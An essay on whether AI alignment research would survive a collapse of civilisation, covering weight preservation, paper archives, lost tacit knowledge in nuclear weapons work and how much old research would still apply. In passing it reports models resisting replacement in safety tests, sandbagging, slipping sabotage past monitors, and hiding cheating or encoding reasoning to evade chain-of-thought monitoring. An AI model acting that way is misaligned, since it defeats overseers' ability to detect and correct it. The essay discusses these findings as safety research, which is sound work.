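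Anthropic gives four reasons for preserving the weights of retired models: some Claude models took harmful actions in safety tests when they faced replacement, some users are attached to particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and the models might conceivably have interests that matter morally. A collapse isn't among these reasons. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full use of its retirement process, after the company retired that model on 5 January 2026. Anthropic usually shuts retired models down entirely, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that it made an exception for Opus 3 and hasn't promised the same for later models.

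Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights would do little for a later society. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but noted the criticism that it lasts only as long as the company. He suggested that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closed. But a catastrophe that set technology back a century would almost certainly end both Anthropic and any ordinary successor, so the weights would survive only if a copy could last without an owner.

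Making weights hard to destroy could also be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic discovers extremely dangerous abilities in a model it has already released, such as skill at building biological weapons or improving itself. The company would then have to shut the model down very quickly, and he writes that its data centres ought to have sprinklers full of petrol. Copies stored in glass in a dozen secret vaults would survive such a shutdown. An archive of papers creates much less of this problem, although some papers on dangerous capabilities might be an exception.

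### Survivors who still have a superintelligence

If the collapse comes after a successful first attempt at alignment, the survivors might have a superintelligent AI to help them. A commenter guessed that they would very likely manage to save its weights if they tried hard. Some of the old hardware would still work for the first couple of decades, and the AI could advise them and perhaps operate robots. They could move the weights from solid-state drives to hard disks, and later to a more durable medium. Meanwhile, they could work out the smallest industrial base that could keep a few copies of the AI running indefinitely.

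Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution that invests in its own stability could spread its AI systems, and everything it needs to rebuild, around the world. They also argue that a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive a few years without sunlight by using other sources of energy. Several rival powers might not make the same preparations before a war.

The plan also needs at least one working data centre, a power supply and people willing to run both. These are more likely to remain after a pandemic than after a nuclear war or a ban on AI.

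If the plan succeeds, though, humanity would not have to solve alignment again, so the commenter's argument is mainly a reason to lower q, the chance of a catastrophic setback. Humanity would face the problem again only if the survivors failed to preserve the AI or never tried, and in those cases other digital records would probably have fared badly too.

### Plans for an archive

The preservation plan on the two forums proposed "alignment backup kits". Volunteers around the world would receive small grants to hide copies of the research in safe places. A basic kit would hold only work from before the collapse, while an advanced one would let people keep adding to the archive for a long time afterwards. The plan suggested using a dataset of alignment research that EleutherAI, a group of AI researchers, was assembling. It also included refuges for the researchers. Its author offered seed money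 but wrote that anything really valuable would need major funders.

Printing the contents would be easy. As an illustration, suppose the library has 10,000 papers and essays of 20 pages each.

- 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 pages, or 100,000 sheets printed on both sides
- 100,000 sheets × 5 grams = 500 kilograms
- 100,000 sheets × 0.1 millimetres = a stack 10 metres high

That would fill a few bookcases. A selection of the 500 most useful documents would weigh 25 kilograms and take up half a metre of shelf. One commenter on MacAskill's essay thought the most important algorithmic ideas in AI could fit into a small book, if readers were willing to do a lot of work to implement them.

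Small kits are also practical to make in large numbers. If each of 300 kits had only a 1 percent chance of surviving and reaching the right people, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95 percent. The kits would need different materials and hiding places for their outcomes to be even roughly independent.

MacAskill proposes something similar, with printed paper, microfilm and etched metal in several locations. The metal may not last, according to comments on the kit plan, because cheap metals corrode and people melt down expensive ones. Stainless steel seems a good compromise, but the longest weathering study one commenter could find lasted ten years. A millimetre of corrosion that would be harmless on a thick beam would erase lettering a tenth of a millimetre deep.

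The Arch Mission Foundation has put an archive on the Moon, where there is no rain to damage it and nobody to melt it down. A forum participant who had proposed storing data on the Moon ranked resurrecting civilisation last of six plans, after preventing catastrophes, containing them, keeping civilisation going, recovering from collapse and maintaining refuges. Another participant thought data on the Moon would be a sixth priority at best and unlikely ever to be useful. A society that could fetch the archive would already have rockets and probably computers. That would still be early enough for alignment research, but the society would have to know that the archive existed.

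Actual preparations appear modest. A commenter on the kit plan had printed several copies of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a long collection of essays by Yudkowsky, in the hope that some would survive a global catastrophe. When a reader of MacAskill's essay asked whether somebody should print AI safety papers and store them safely, he replied that it could be very cheap and very valuable for its cost. Another reader had made a downloadable archive that could hold such papers, but hadn't updated it for a couple of years and asked whether anyone had a good collection to add.

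## Whether the know-how of researchers would survive

A later laboratory could recover every alignment paper of the 2020s and still lack some of what the researchers knew. Papers usually describe the training run that worked, but seldom explain how the researchers chose its settings or how they could tell early on that a previous run was going wrong. A model that suddenly does better on a safety test may have become safer or may have learned to recognise the test, and experience helps researchers guess which. Researchers also remember failed ideas that were never published, so people who have only the papers will probably try some of them again.

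Researchers could easily write down some of this know-how, such as which experiments failed, but other skills are harder to put into words. Nobody seems to have measured how much of alignment research depends on these harder-to-record skills, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

### How many specialists would be left

Drawing on Rodriguez's work, MacAskill thinks skills like small-scale farming and improvising a power supply would survive a collapse, because so many people have them. But very few people do alignment research, and he expects a collapse that killed 90 to 99 percent of humanity to kill most of those researchers and leave the rest struggling to stay alive.

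If everyone has the same chance of dying, the expected number of survivors in a field is its size multiplied by the share of people who survive. With n specialists and a death rate m, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − mⁿ, provided the deaths are independent. The table gives both figures for round group sizes chosen for illustration.

| Group | 90% of people die | 99% die | 99.9% die |
|---|---|---|---|
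| 1 billion farmers | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 alignment researchers | 100 (near certain) | 10 (near certain) | 1 (63%) |
| 20 experts in one alignment method | 2 (88%) | 0.2 (18%) | 0.02 (2%) |

The bottom row matters most, because an interpretability researcher can't replace an expert in training methods. The real figures could also be worse than those in the table, because many alignment researchers work in or near San Francisco and London, which a nuclear war would probably hit.

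Even if a hundred researchers survived the collapse, all of them would die long before the end of a two-century recovery. Their skills could reach later researchers only through several generations of students, none of whom would have an AI model to practise on. The number of survivors therefore matters mainly for short setbacks and for how much people write down in the first years after the collapse.

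### Building the bomb again

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if design stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". People could make them again, but they would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough for this to happen. Most experts thought humanity couldn't lose the ability to make the weapons, since the physics is public.

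For a 1995 paper on nuclear weapons design, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing experts. Interviewees told them that new designers took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he couldn't. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

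Some of these people had a reason to stress their own judgement, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. The history of later weapons programmes is better evidence. If documents were enough, a country with a good description of a working bomb should have built one much faster than the Americans built the first. MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

| Programme | What its designers had from earlier ones | Start and first test | Years |
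|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942–1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description of the American bomb | 1945–1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | Former Los Alamos staff and a manual they wrote from memory | 1947–1952 | 5 |
| France | No known design | 1955–1960 | 5 |
| China | Shredded but legible Soviet notes on implosion | about 1955–1964 | 9 |

The Soviet diagram came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. The diagram let the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches at once, but they still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. The British could list the parts of the bomb clearly but didn't always know how to make them. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and they filled the gaps with PVC tape.

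These times are a poor measure of the value of documents, because every country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and Britain had less money and struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. The first test in each of these countries seems to have succeeded, which MacKenzie accepts as evidence against a strong version of the thesis. He also advises caution because later teams know roughly how hard the task is, engineers can bring relevant skills from nuclear power and conventional weapons, and there may be simpler ways to build a crude bomb.

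The second of these reasons applies strongly to alignment. A society close to building superintelligence will already have trained many weaker systems, so its engineers will have learned much of the know-how for themselves.

People relearning alignment may not be able to learn the last part, aligning a superintelligence, through trial and error as nuclear weapons designers did. The first two tests by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed so badly that one left the tower holding the bomb standing. The staff tried again and eventually succeeded. People relearning alignment could make many such mistakes with weak models, but a mistake with a superintelligence might be permanent or might go unnoticed.

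### The lost recipe for Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, tried to make it again after a break of many years. NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. Staff worked out the process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos journal article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

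In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant on standby.

People disagree about how much of this came from lost knowledge. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied forgetting the recipe but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made the work harder. The Center blamed bad management. GAO's findings partly support that view, since the new factory opened about a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long.

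The case is mildly encouraging for alignment. NNSA did make Fogbank again, and the $69 million was only about 2 percent of the warhead programme's estimated cost in 2009. But the break in production lasted less than two decades, and NNSA still had its laboratories, its pilot plant and a clear idea of what the finished material should be like. Researchers after a collapse might have none of these.

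Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that NNSA only had to pay more attention to Fogbank, and it identifies an impurity as the key to the problem. If the original workers didn't know that the impurity mattered, even careful records would have left it out. Similarly, an alignment training method might work partly because of something in the data that nobody has noticed. A later laboratory that followed the published method with cleaner data could then get a worse result without knowing why.

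### Skill loss in small populations

Skills can also disappear without any catastrophe. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but a few happen to do better. A larger group is likely to have a better best learner, whom the next generation then copies. The average level of skill changes each generation by

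Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is the amount of skill a typical learner loses in copying, and β measures how much learners' results vary. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the probability distribution that Henrich chose.) The skill stays level when

N = e^(α ÷ β − 0.577)

A group needs about 616 learners to keep a difficult skill with an α of 7 and a β of 1. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 1.9 units per generation. With 400 it falls by 0.4, and with 40 by 2.7. An easy skill with an α of 3 needs only 12 learners. A fall in population can therefore wipe out the hardest skills and leave the simple ones intact, which fits MacAskill's contrast between farming and alignment research.

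Henrich's main example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had very simple tools, lacked the bone tools their ancestors had used, and no longer ate fish. Henrich attributed this to the small number of people anyone could learn from.

Critics have questioned nearly every part of this explanation. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the number and complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the risks of their environment than on population. The Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because other food gave them more energy for the same effort, and they may never have had some of the tools they supposedly lost. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the wider archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't support population size as the explanation either.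 Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a small population has lost skills this way, although the model shows that it could happen.

The model also fits written science poorly. A student can read a proof written a century ago, and the proof doesn't get worse each time somebody learns it. Copying losses mainly affect the alignment research skills that people learn by working together. For those skills, N would be the number of people doing the work, which could be zero after a collapse. The skills would then be lost in one generation, however easy they were to copy.

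### Skill stored in AI systems

The number of surviving specialists would matter much less if a few AI systems with the same skills kept working, as one of MacAskill's commenters expected. Modern systems learn from examples and can pick up skills that nobody has written down as rules, although in the 1990s MacKenzie called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human skill into machines. Engineers can also copy a trained system exactly, whereas a human expert needs years to train each successor.

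An AI system that had helped with alignment research for several years might remember, or have learned from the records, which experiments failed and what the warning signs were. It could teach this to survivors who had never met an alignment researcher. If the survivors expected the hardware to fail, they could spend its last years asking it questions and printing the answers, which would put some of the unwritten skill on paper.

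The main weakness is that somebody has to keep the system running or preserve its weights. The idea matters most if the collapse comes before the first attempt and the survivors have a capable system but not an aligned superintelligence. Even then, the system's advice would cover only how to align the models people had built before the collapse. The survivors would also have to judge that advice without experts' help.

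### Havens for researchers

The preservation plan posted on the two forums proposed saving researchers as well as their papers. Someone would draw up a list of researchers to evacuate and provide them with instructions and reliable transport to a haven. They would move there in moments of extreme danger, before any disaster had happened. A founder would have to buy the site, stock it and settle some people there in advance. The site should be far from big cities but close enough to a transport hub to reach, and its farms or fisheries should produce enough surplus food to free some residents for research.

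The plan also called for clear rules about who could join, because too many refugees could exhaust the food supply. These rules would be hard to enforce against starving neighbours. The haven's surplus would limit how many researchers it could support. If nine people have to farm or do other essential work to support one researcher, a haven with 20 researchers needs 200 working adults, most of whom would have to believe that the research was worth their labour. A haven that lasted 200 years would also have to train about eight generations of replacements.

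The author hoped that basic theoretical research could continue while work on more capable AI stopped for decades or longer. Researchers with paper and a blackboard could study logic, probability and game theory. They could try to define precisely what it means for an AI to accept correction, or to prove that honesty is an AI's best strategy under some scheme of oversight. They could also write textbooks, which may be the most useful thing the first generation could do, because its members would still remember how the experiments went.

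Without computers, surviving researchers couldn't do much with neural networks. Running even a tiny network with a million weights once takes about a million multiplications. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need almost a year, and training the network would take many thousands of runs. During the Second World War, a group of women at Los Alamos did work like this on mechanical calculators, but on a much smaller problem.

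A haven would therefore preserve theory better than practical skill, and theorists can badly misjudge the practical side of a problem. According to MacKenzie, before Los Alamos opened, its future director J. Robert Oppenheimer expected about six people to be able to solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The laboratory's technical staff grew to around 3,000, largely because many engineering tasks that looked simple turned out to be difficult.

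American nuclear weapons designers have faced a milder version of the haven's problem since the United States stopped nuclear testing. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories tried to train new scientists to maintain weapons they couldn't test. According to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the NNSA, said that the remaining staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. The laboratories still had supercomputers, decades of test data and experienced colleagues to ask. A farming community would have only the experienced colleagues, and would lose them after the first few decades.

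MacAskill suggests a more ambitious refuge, a secure and well-supplied site that keeps advanced technology working through the disaster. With their own power supply, computers and spare parts, researchers there could keep training small models for some years. The site would cost far more than a farm with a library, but unlike the farm, it could let researchers keep using their experimental skills.

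## Which alignment work would still be useful, and which would be rediscovered anyway

The carry-over, τ, is roughly the product of three numbers, one for each of the questions that determine it:

τ = s · u · (1 − r)

- s is the chance that the knowledge survives and reaches the people making the later attempt
- u is the share of it that still applies to their systems
- r is the chance that they would find the applicable part in time without it

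If s is 0.3, u is 0.5 and r is 0.7, all invented values, then τ = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045. Work that lowers the risk of the first attempt by 2 percentage points would then lower the risk of the later one by 0.09 percentage points. A perfect archive would raise s to 1 but τ only to 0.15, so with these values better storage can't recover most of the value of the work.

The true figure is probably lower still because u and r tend to rise together. If the later AI resembles today's, the old research is more likely to apply, but people are also more likely to rediscover it. Suppose the later AI is equally likely to be much like today's (u = 0.9, r = 0.9) or very different (u = 0.1, r = 0.5). Then u and r still average 0.5 and 0.7, but the average of u(1 − r) is 0.07 instead of 0.15, and τ falls from 0.045 to 0.021.

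### A method that dated in about a year

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read these steps and may catch the model planning to cheat. In a mid-2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

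These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary text, and judged it less likely than Sol overall to break safety and security restrictions. The company still monitors Astra's reasoning, but concluded that it also needs ways to audit models without reading their reasoning. Monitoring reasoning has become somewhat less effective in little more than a year, even though no records were lost.

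One reason may be that newer models need to write less down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A looped one passes its data through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before it writes a word. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Outside researchers can't easily check how much looping matters. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that most openly available looped models are only base models, and that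 few reason well enough to study.

An alignment method that is out of date by the end of one society's AI development could still be useful to a later society when it starts developing AI. The later society's early, weaker models might write out their reasoning much as the models of 2025 did, so a 2025 guide to reading chains of thought could help its researchers at that stage. The guide would be of little use once they had heavily looped models.

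### What would still apply, by kind of work

General theory stays useful longest, because a theorem remains true wherever its assumptions hold. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a limit that year on how much step-by-step computation a transformer can do without writing it down. The result will still be true in two hundred years, but looping lets a network do more steps between words, so a laboratory with a different design would have to work out the limit again. Theory about incentives assumes less about the machine and should apply more widely. Later mathematicians could rediscover much of it, but they would first need a reason to look, and such theory is hard to sell.

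Records of failures are useful to anyone who trains AI in a similar way. In 2025 Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training for bad reasoning in its chain of thought. The model kept cheating to get a high score, but its written reasoning now looked harmless. McCarthy and colleagues penalised specific strings of text the same year, and their models learned to encode their reasoning. A laboratory that didn't know about these experiments might well try the same penalties, see the bad reasoning disappear and think it had solved the problem.

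Other failures are easier to notice. Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour have produced blackmail, deception and cheating, according to the news site Transformer. Researchers also build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately misalign in a particular way so that they can study the problem and test remedies. A later laboratory that used these methods would probably find most of the common failures within a few years, so the old records would help most with failures that researchers could mistake for successes.

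Training methods are more likely to be reinvented. OpenAI reports that new training techniques made Astra much more resistant than Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Any company that sells access to a powerful model will want similar techniques. Many current methods also depend on how the model first learned. Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow a written constitution, which works only because Claude already understands words like "helpful" and "harmless" from the human writing it learned from. A society whose AI learned mainly by trial and error in simulations would have little use for the constitution.

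Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and their findings about particular networks would keep almost none of their value. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's models chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. This finding describes only that network, so it would be mainly of historical interest if the network no longer existed. Even a new network of the same design would store what it learned differently. The tools the researchers used might transfer, since other networks also consist of layers of numbers.

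Tests are somewhere in between. Guan and colleagues built a set of tests in 2026 to track how well people can monitor different models, and found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. The scores will soon be out of date, but the design of the tests should stay useful for longer. Kim, in *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, suggests another kind of test, in which testers plant weaknesses in a coding problem and see whether the AI exploits them. The weaknesses would have to be superhumanly complex to catch a superhuman AI cheating. Kim wants a process for continually making new tests, because no fixed set will work for all future systems. An archive could preserve both the tests and instructions for designing new ones.

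The last kind is a bare record that something worked. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI mentions improvements at stages from choosing the training data to grading the model's answers. Somebody who found only this summary would know that progress was possible and roughly where to look, but not what to do. That would still help, just as knowing that an atomic bomb was possible helped the countries that built one after the Americans.

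Records of tests on today's models would soon become redundant, since a later laboratory could run the same kind of test on its own early models. It would be far more valuable to have a record that a particular method had aligned a superintelligence, because nobody could safely learn that by trial and error.

The table puts numbers on these judgements for a later society that also builds large neural networks. The numbers are guesses and aren't based on data. The last column gives the carry-over assuming the records survive.

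| Kind of work | Still applies (u) | Found in time anyway (r) | u(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General theory | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Records of failures | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| Training methods | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Findings about particular networks | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Tests and how to design them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Record of success with today's models | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Record of success with a superintelligence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

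A high carry-over doesn't make work valuable if the work did little for the first attempt. Suppose theory lowers the first attempt's risk by 0.2 points and training methods lower it by 2 points. With the figures above, theory then lowers the later risk by 0.06 points and training methods lower it by 0.1. So it could still be reasonable to research training methods today, though theory might be a better choice for a small archive because it takes up little space and goes out of date slowly.

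### Why people would find much of it again

Peter Salib, commenting on MacAskill's essay, argued that many alignment methods are closely related to the methods that make AI capable, so people who had rediscovered how to build advanced AI would probably have rediscovered much of alignment too. He thinks that the easier alignment turns out to be, the more likely this is.

His example is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and developers strengthen whatever earns a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from people's judgements. It has three steps:

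1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these preferences.
3. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

The usual formula for the second step gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

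P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the two scores. The chance is 50 percent if they are equal, 73 percent if A scores one point higher, and 95 percent if A scores three points higher.

Kim recounts that researchers proposed RLHF in 2017 and that about five years later it was crucial in making large language models useful. A model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. A company that wanted to sell it as an assistant would have to teach it to follow instructions, and asking people which answers they prefer is a fairly obvious way to start. So even a society that had never had an alignment field would probably arrive at something like RLHF, though perhaps a few years later than it could have.

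This supports a high r for RLHF much more than for alignment research in general. Developers have a commercial reason to find methods that make a product pleasant and obedient. They have less reason to look for misbehaviour that customers never notice, especially if fixing it makes the model slower or more expensive. Baker's result is an example of this difference. The penalty made the model's reasoning look better, but the model kept cheating.

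Kim raises the possibility that AI systems will come to do most alignment research, and that a year of today's progress might take them a day. This would make r higher for almost everything, because a later society with such systems could quickly reproduce most of what an archive held. The archive would matter mainly before the society had them. Kim makes an exception for designing tests, which seems to need deep understanding and may be hard to automate.

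However, the later society would need to know whether to trust its AI researchers before relying on their results. Kim expects the first AI researchers to be weak enough that people would catch most of their attempts at deception and stop using those systems. If he is right, the society could also learn to oversee AI researchers by trial and error. If the systems improve too quickly for that, old research on overseeing AI could be most useful in the short period before people hand the work over to AI.

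### Methods that people would find too late

The difficult part of r is the condition "in time". Researchers can usually rediscover a method if lacking it causes problems they can see and survive. *AGI Ruin*, a well-known list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, holds that failing on the first really dangerous attempt at alignment is fatal. If a method isn't needed until that attempt, engineers might never find it by experiment, however capable they are.

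Today's methods haven't been tested on superintelligence either, and Salib said it is uncertain whether they will work on it. A later society could therefore rediscover every method that works on weaker models and still lack the ones it needs to align superintelligence.

The usual answer is that AI improves in small steps. Anthropic's Leike argues in Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. Developers also hope to have weaker, trusted AI systems monitor stronger ones, so that no step is too large for the previous generation to oversee. A later society could use the same approach, and if the steps were small enough, it might find even the last methods in time.

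*AGI Ruin* gives a reason to doubt that the steps will stay small near human level. AlphaZero passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day. General research ability may not grow that fast, because an AI can't run most experiments as quickly as it can play Go. Still, a society could be wrong to expect several years between human-level AI and superintelligence.

The effect on carry-over is large. Suppose half the value of present work comes from methods needed for weaker models, with an r of 0.9, and half from methods needed only for superintelligence, with an r of 0.2. If s is 0.3 and u is 0.5 for both, the first half has a carry-over of 0.015 and the second 0.12, eight times as much. In practice u would probably be lower for the second half, since nobody has tested those methods on a superintelligence, but it would have to fall to about 0.06 to cancel the advantage.

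### Losing alignment knowledge but keeping the rest

MacAskill considers two extremes, in which a later society inherits nearly all alignment knowledge or nearly none, but he leaves out what that society knows about building AI. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt suggested that the gap between alignment knowledge and AI-building knowledge might matter more than how much alignment knowledge survives. The worst case would then be a society that had lost all alignment knowledge but still knew how to build highly effective AI. MacAskill replied that keeping alignment knowledge is good in any case because people can use it later, which is true but doesn't answer the point about the worst case.

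Such a gap could easily open. One of MacAskill's commenters, mentioned earlier, thought the most important algorithmic ideas in AI would fit in a small book, and doubted that preserving information would make much difference, since it was hard to imagine civilisation floundering for lack of it. But a small book is easy to copy and hide, and people would have a commercial motive to look for it. If alignment depends on a longer record of failures and small corrections, survivors could end up with the algorithms but little of that record.

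The size of the gap is uncertain, because some alignment ideas are short too. The core of RLHF takes about a page, and so does the warning about penalising bad reasoning. An editor could add a chapter of such ideas to the small book without making it much longer. It would be harder to condense the judgement needed to tell whether a method had really worked.

Cotton-Barratt then doubted his own argument. He wrote that knowing how to build capable AI also makes meaningful alignment research easier, and that this might matter more than the old alignment knowledge. Researchers can't study how a language model deceives people until they have one that can. He added that this assumes computing power will be the bottleneck.

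Two invented cases show why the assumption matters. In the first, chips are scarce. With the best algorithms, they can support useful models in year 0 and superintelligence in year 15. A laboratory that has the small book from the start can study capable models for 15 years before the dangerous attempt. A laboratory without the book that finds the algorithms in year 12 has only three years, so in this case the book makes the attempt safer.

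In the second case, the society already has plenty of powerful chips, developed for other purposes, and lacks only ideas. If it had to find the algorithms one at a time over 30 years, its models would improve gradually and its researchers could learn from each generation. With the book, engineers could build the final version in three years, so the same knowledge would remove most of the time for alignment research.

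Whether preserving knowledge of AI capabilities is good therefore depends largely on when people find it. A book that survivors kept using throughout the recovery would be available before powerful computers were. Records that historians could decipher only with advanced technology might become readable when powerful computers were already common, which is closer to the second case. So an archive of AI algorithms that is hard to read could be more dangerous than one that is easy to read.

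### How an archive could do harm

Matt Putz expected later historians to work hard at recovering old knowledge. If they succeeded, Putz thought, economic growth could speed up and investment in AI and deep learning could come much earlier. Putz thought this could be good, because a richer society has less reason to fight over what it has, or bad, because AI progress is already frighteningly fast and could be even faster then.

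Leaving out papers on capabilities would reduce this danger, but alignment papers can speed up AI too. RLHF is the obvious example, and Kim expects alignment research to contribute even more to AI progress in future, partly because developers need it to build automated researchers. Training methods are therefore a poor choice for an archive, because the later society would probably find them anyway and they might lead it to make its dangerous attempt sooner. Theory and records of failures would speed up AI less, though a detailed account of why a model failed also gives engineers hints on building a better one.

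Even a small harm could outweigh the benefit. In the worked example at the start of the section, an archive that reaches the laboratory lowers the later risk by 2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.3 points. If that risk is otherwise 10 percent, faster progress would cancel the benefit if it alone raised the risk to 10.3 percent. For an archive with a u(1 − r) of 0.5, such as a reliable record of how people had aligned a superintelligence, it would have to raise the risk to 11 percent.

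Old methods could also give the later laboratory false confidence. A guide from 2025 might tell its staff to check that a model's written reasoning makes sense. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* finds that models often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, so their written reasoning does not always show how they got the answer. The staff might trust a reassuring chain of thought from a model that could have done the task without one. An archive should therefore include instructions for using each method, the conditions under which it worked, and the evidence that it was starting to fail.

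The later AI might learn from the archive as well. Haskins and colleagues found in 2026 that models given further training only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their written reasoning. An archive of alignment research would contain many such documents. A society that had recovered a large collection of old writing would be tempted to train its models on all of it, and the models could then learn how their makers planned to catch them. A printed warning on the box to keep the contents out of AI training data would cost almost nothing, but it would help only if the people who trained the models saw it.

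## Whether the later society would handle AI better or worse

An archive's warnings help only if people act on them. In the worked example above, an archive that reached the laboratory lowered the later risk by 0.3 percentage points. In an example from MacAskill, the second society's risk is 15 points higher than the first one's. If differences that large are realistic, how the later society governs itself matters far more than how many old papers it can read.

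### Learning from the collapse

People still disagree about whether anyone can build a superintelligence, but the descendants of those who survived a first attempt and a collapse would know. Putz expected it to be obvious very early that the previous civilisation had reached something like AGI. He thought this would change politics radically and plausibly make the problem easier the second time. For instance, governments could agree on inspections decades before anyone had the chips to train a powerful model or an AI industry to protect.

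Another commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that a collapse also removes old institutions. Bad ones often last because somebody benefits from them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, gives voting as an example. Researchers have known for decades about better methods than electing the candidate with the most votes, but no major institution has made much use of them, because a new method changes who holds power. Survivors could design new institutions knowing how the old ones had failed. But whoever had the food and the weapons would probably write the new rules, and they would have their own interests.

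The cause of the collapse would also affect what the later society learned. A failed AI takeover would be a direct warning about misalignment. After a nuclear war, the records might show that people had aligned a superintelligence and then destroyed themselves some other way, and a reader could reasonably conclude that war is dangerous and AI is safe. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) makes a similar point about the influenza pandemic of 1918. People often cite the pandemic when arguing for better defences against disease, but it did much less to warn anyone about nuclear weapons.

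Beckstead also explained why he wasn't persuaded by the idea that a catastrophe might set industry back further than science and social progress, leaving civilisation more mature when it reached advanced AI. He argued that it is hard to know decades ahead what preparation a technology will need, whereas capable people and good institutions help whatever happens, and a catastrophe would put them at risk.

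### How long the lessons last

MacAskill puts little weight on the memory of disasters. He doesn't think the 1918 pandemic, let alone the plagues of Justinian's time, made the world better prepared for Covid-19. Simon, a commenter, thought the response to Covid-19 was probably better than it would have been without earlier major pandemics, and gave the fast development of vaccines as an example.

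Both could be right, since a poor response can still be better than it would have been without the earlier experience. But Simon's example gives little reason for optimism about a collapse. Laboratories and health agencies worked continuously between 1918 and 2020 and passed on what they had learned, and a collapse would interrupt that work.

Lessons fade, Ord said in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), because humanity mostly learns by trial and error, which only really works while people can still feel the pain. The great powers have not fought each other directly since 1945, which fits this view. Memory of two world wars may be part of the reason, though fear of nuclear weapons would also explain it. Two pandemics a century apart and one long peace are weak evidence for how a society would behave several centuries after a collapse.

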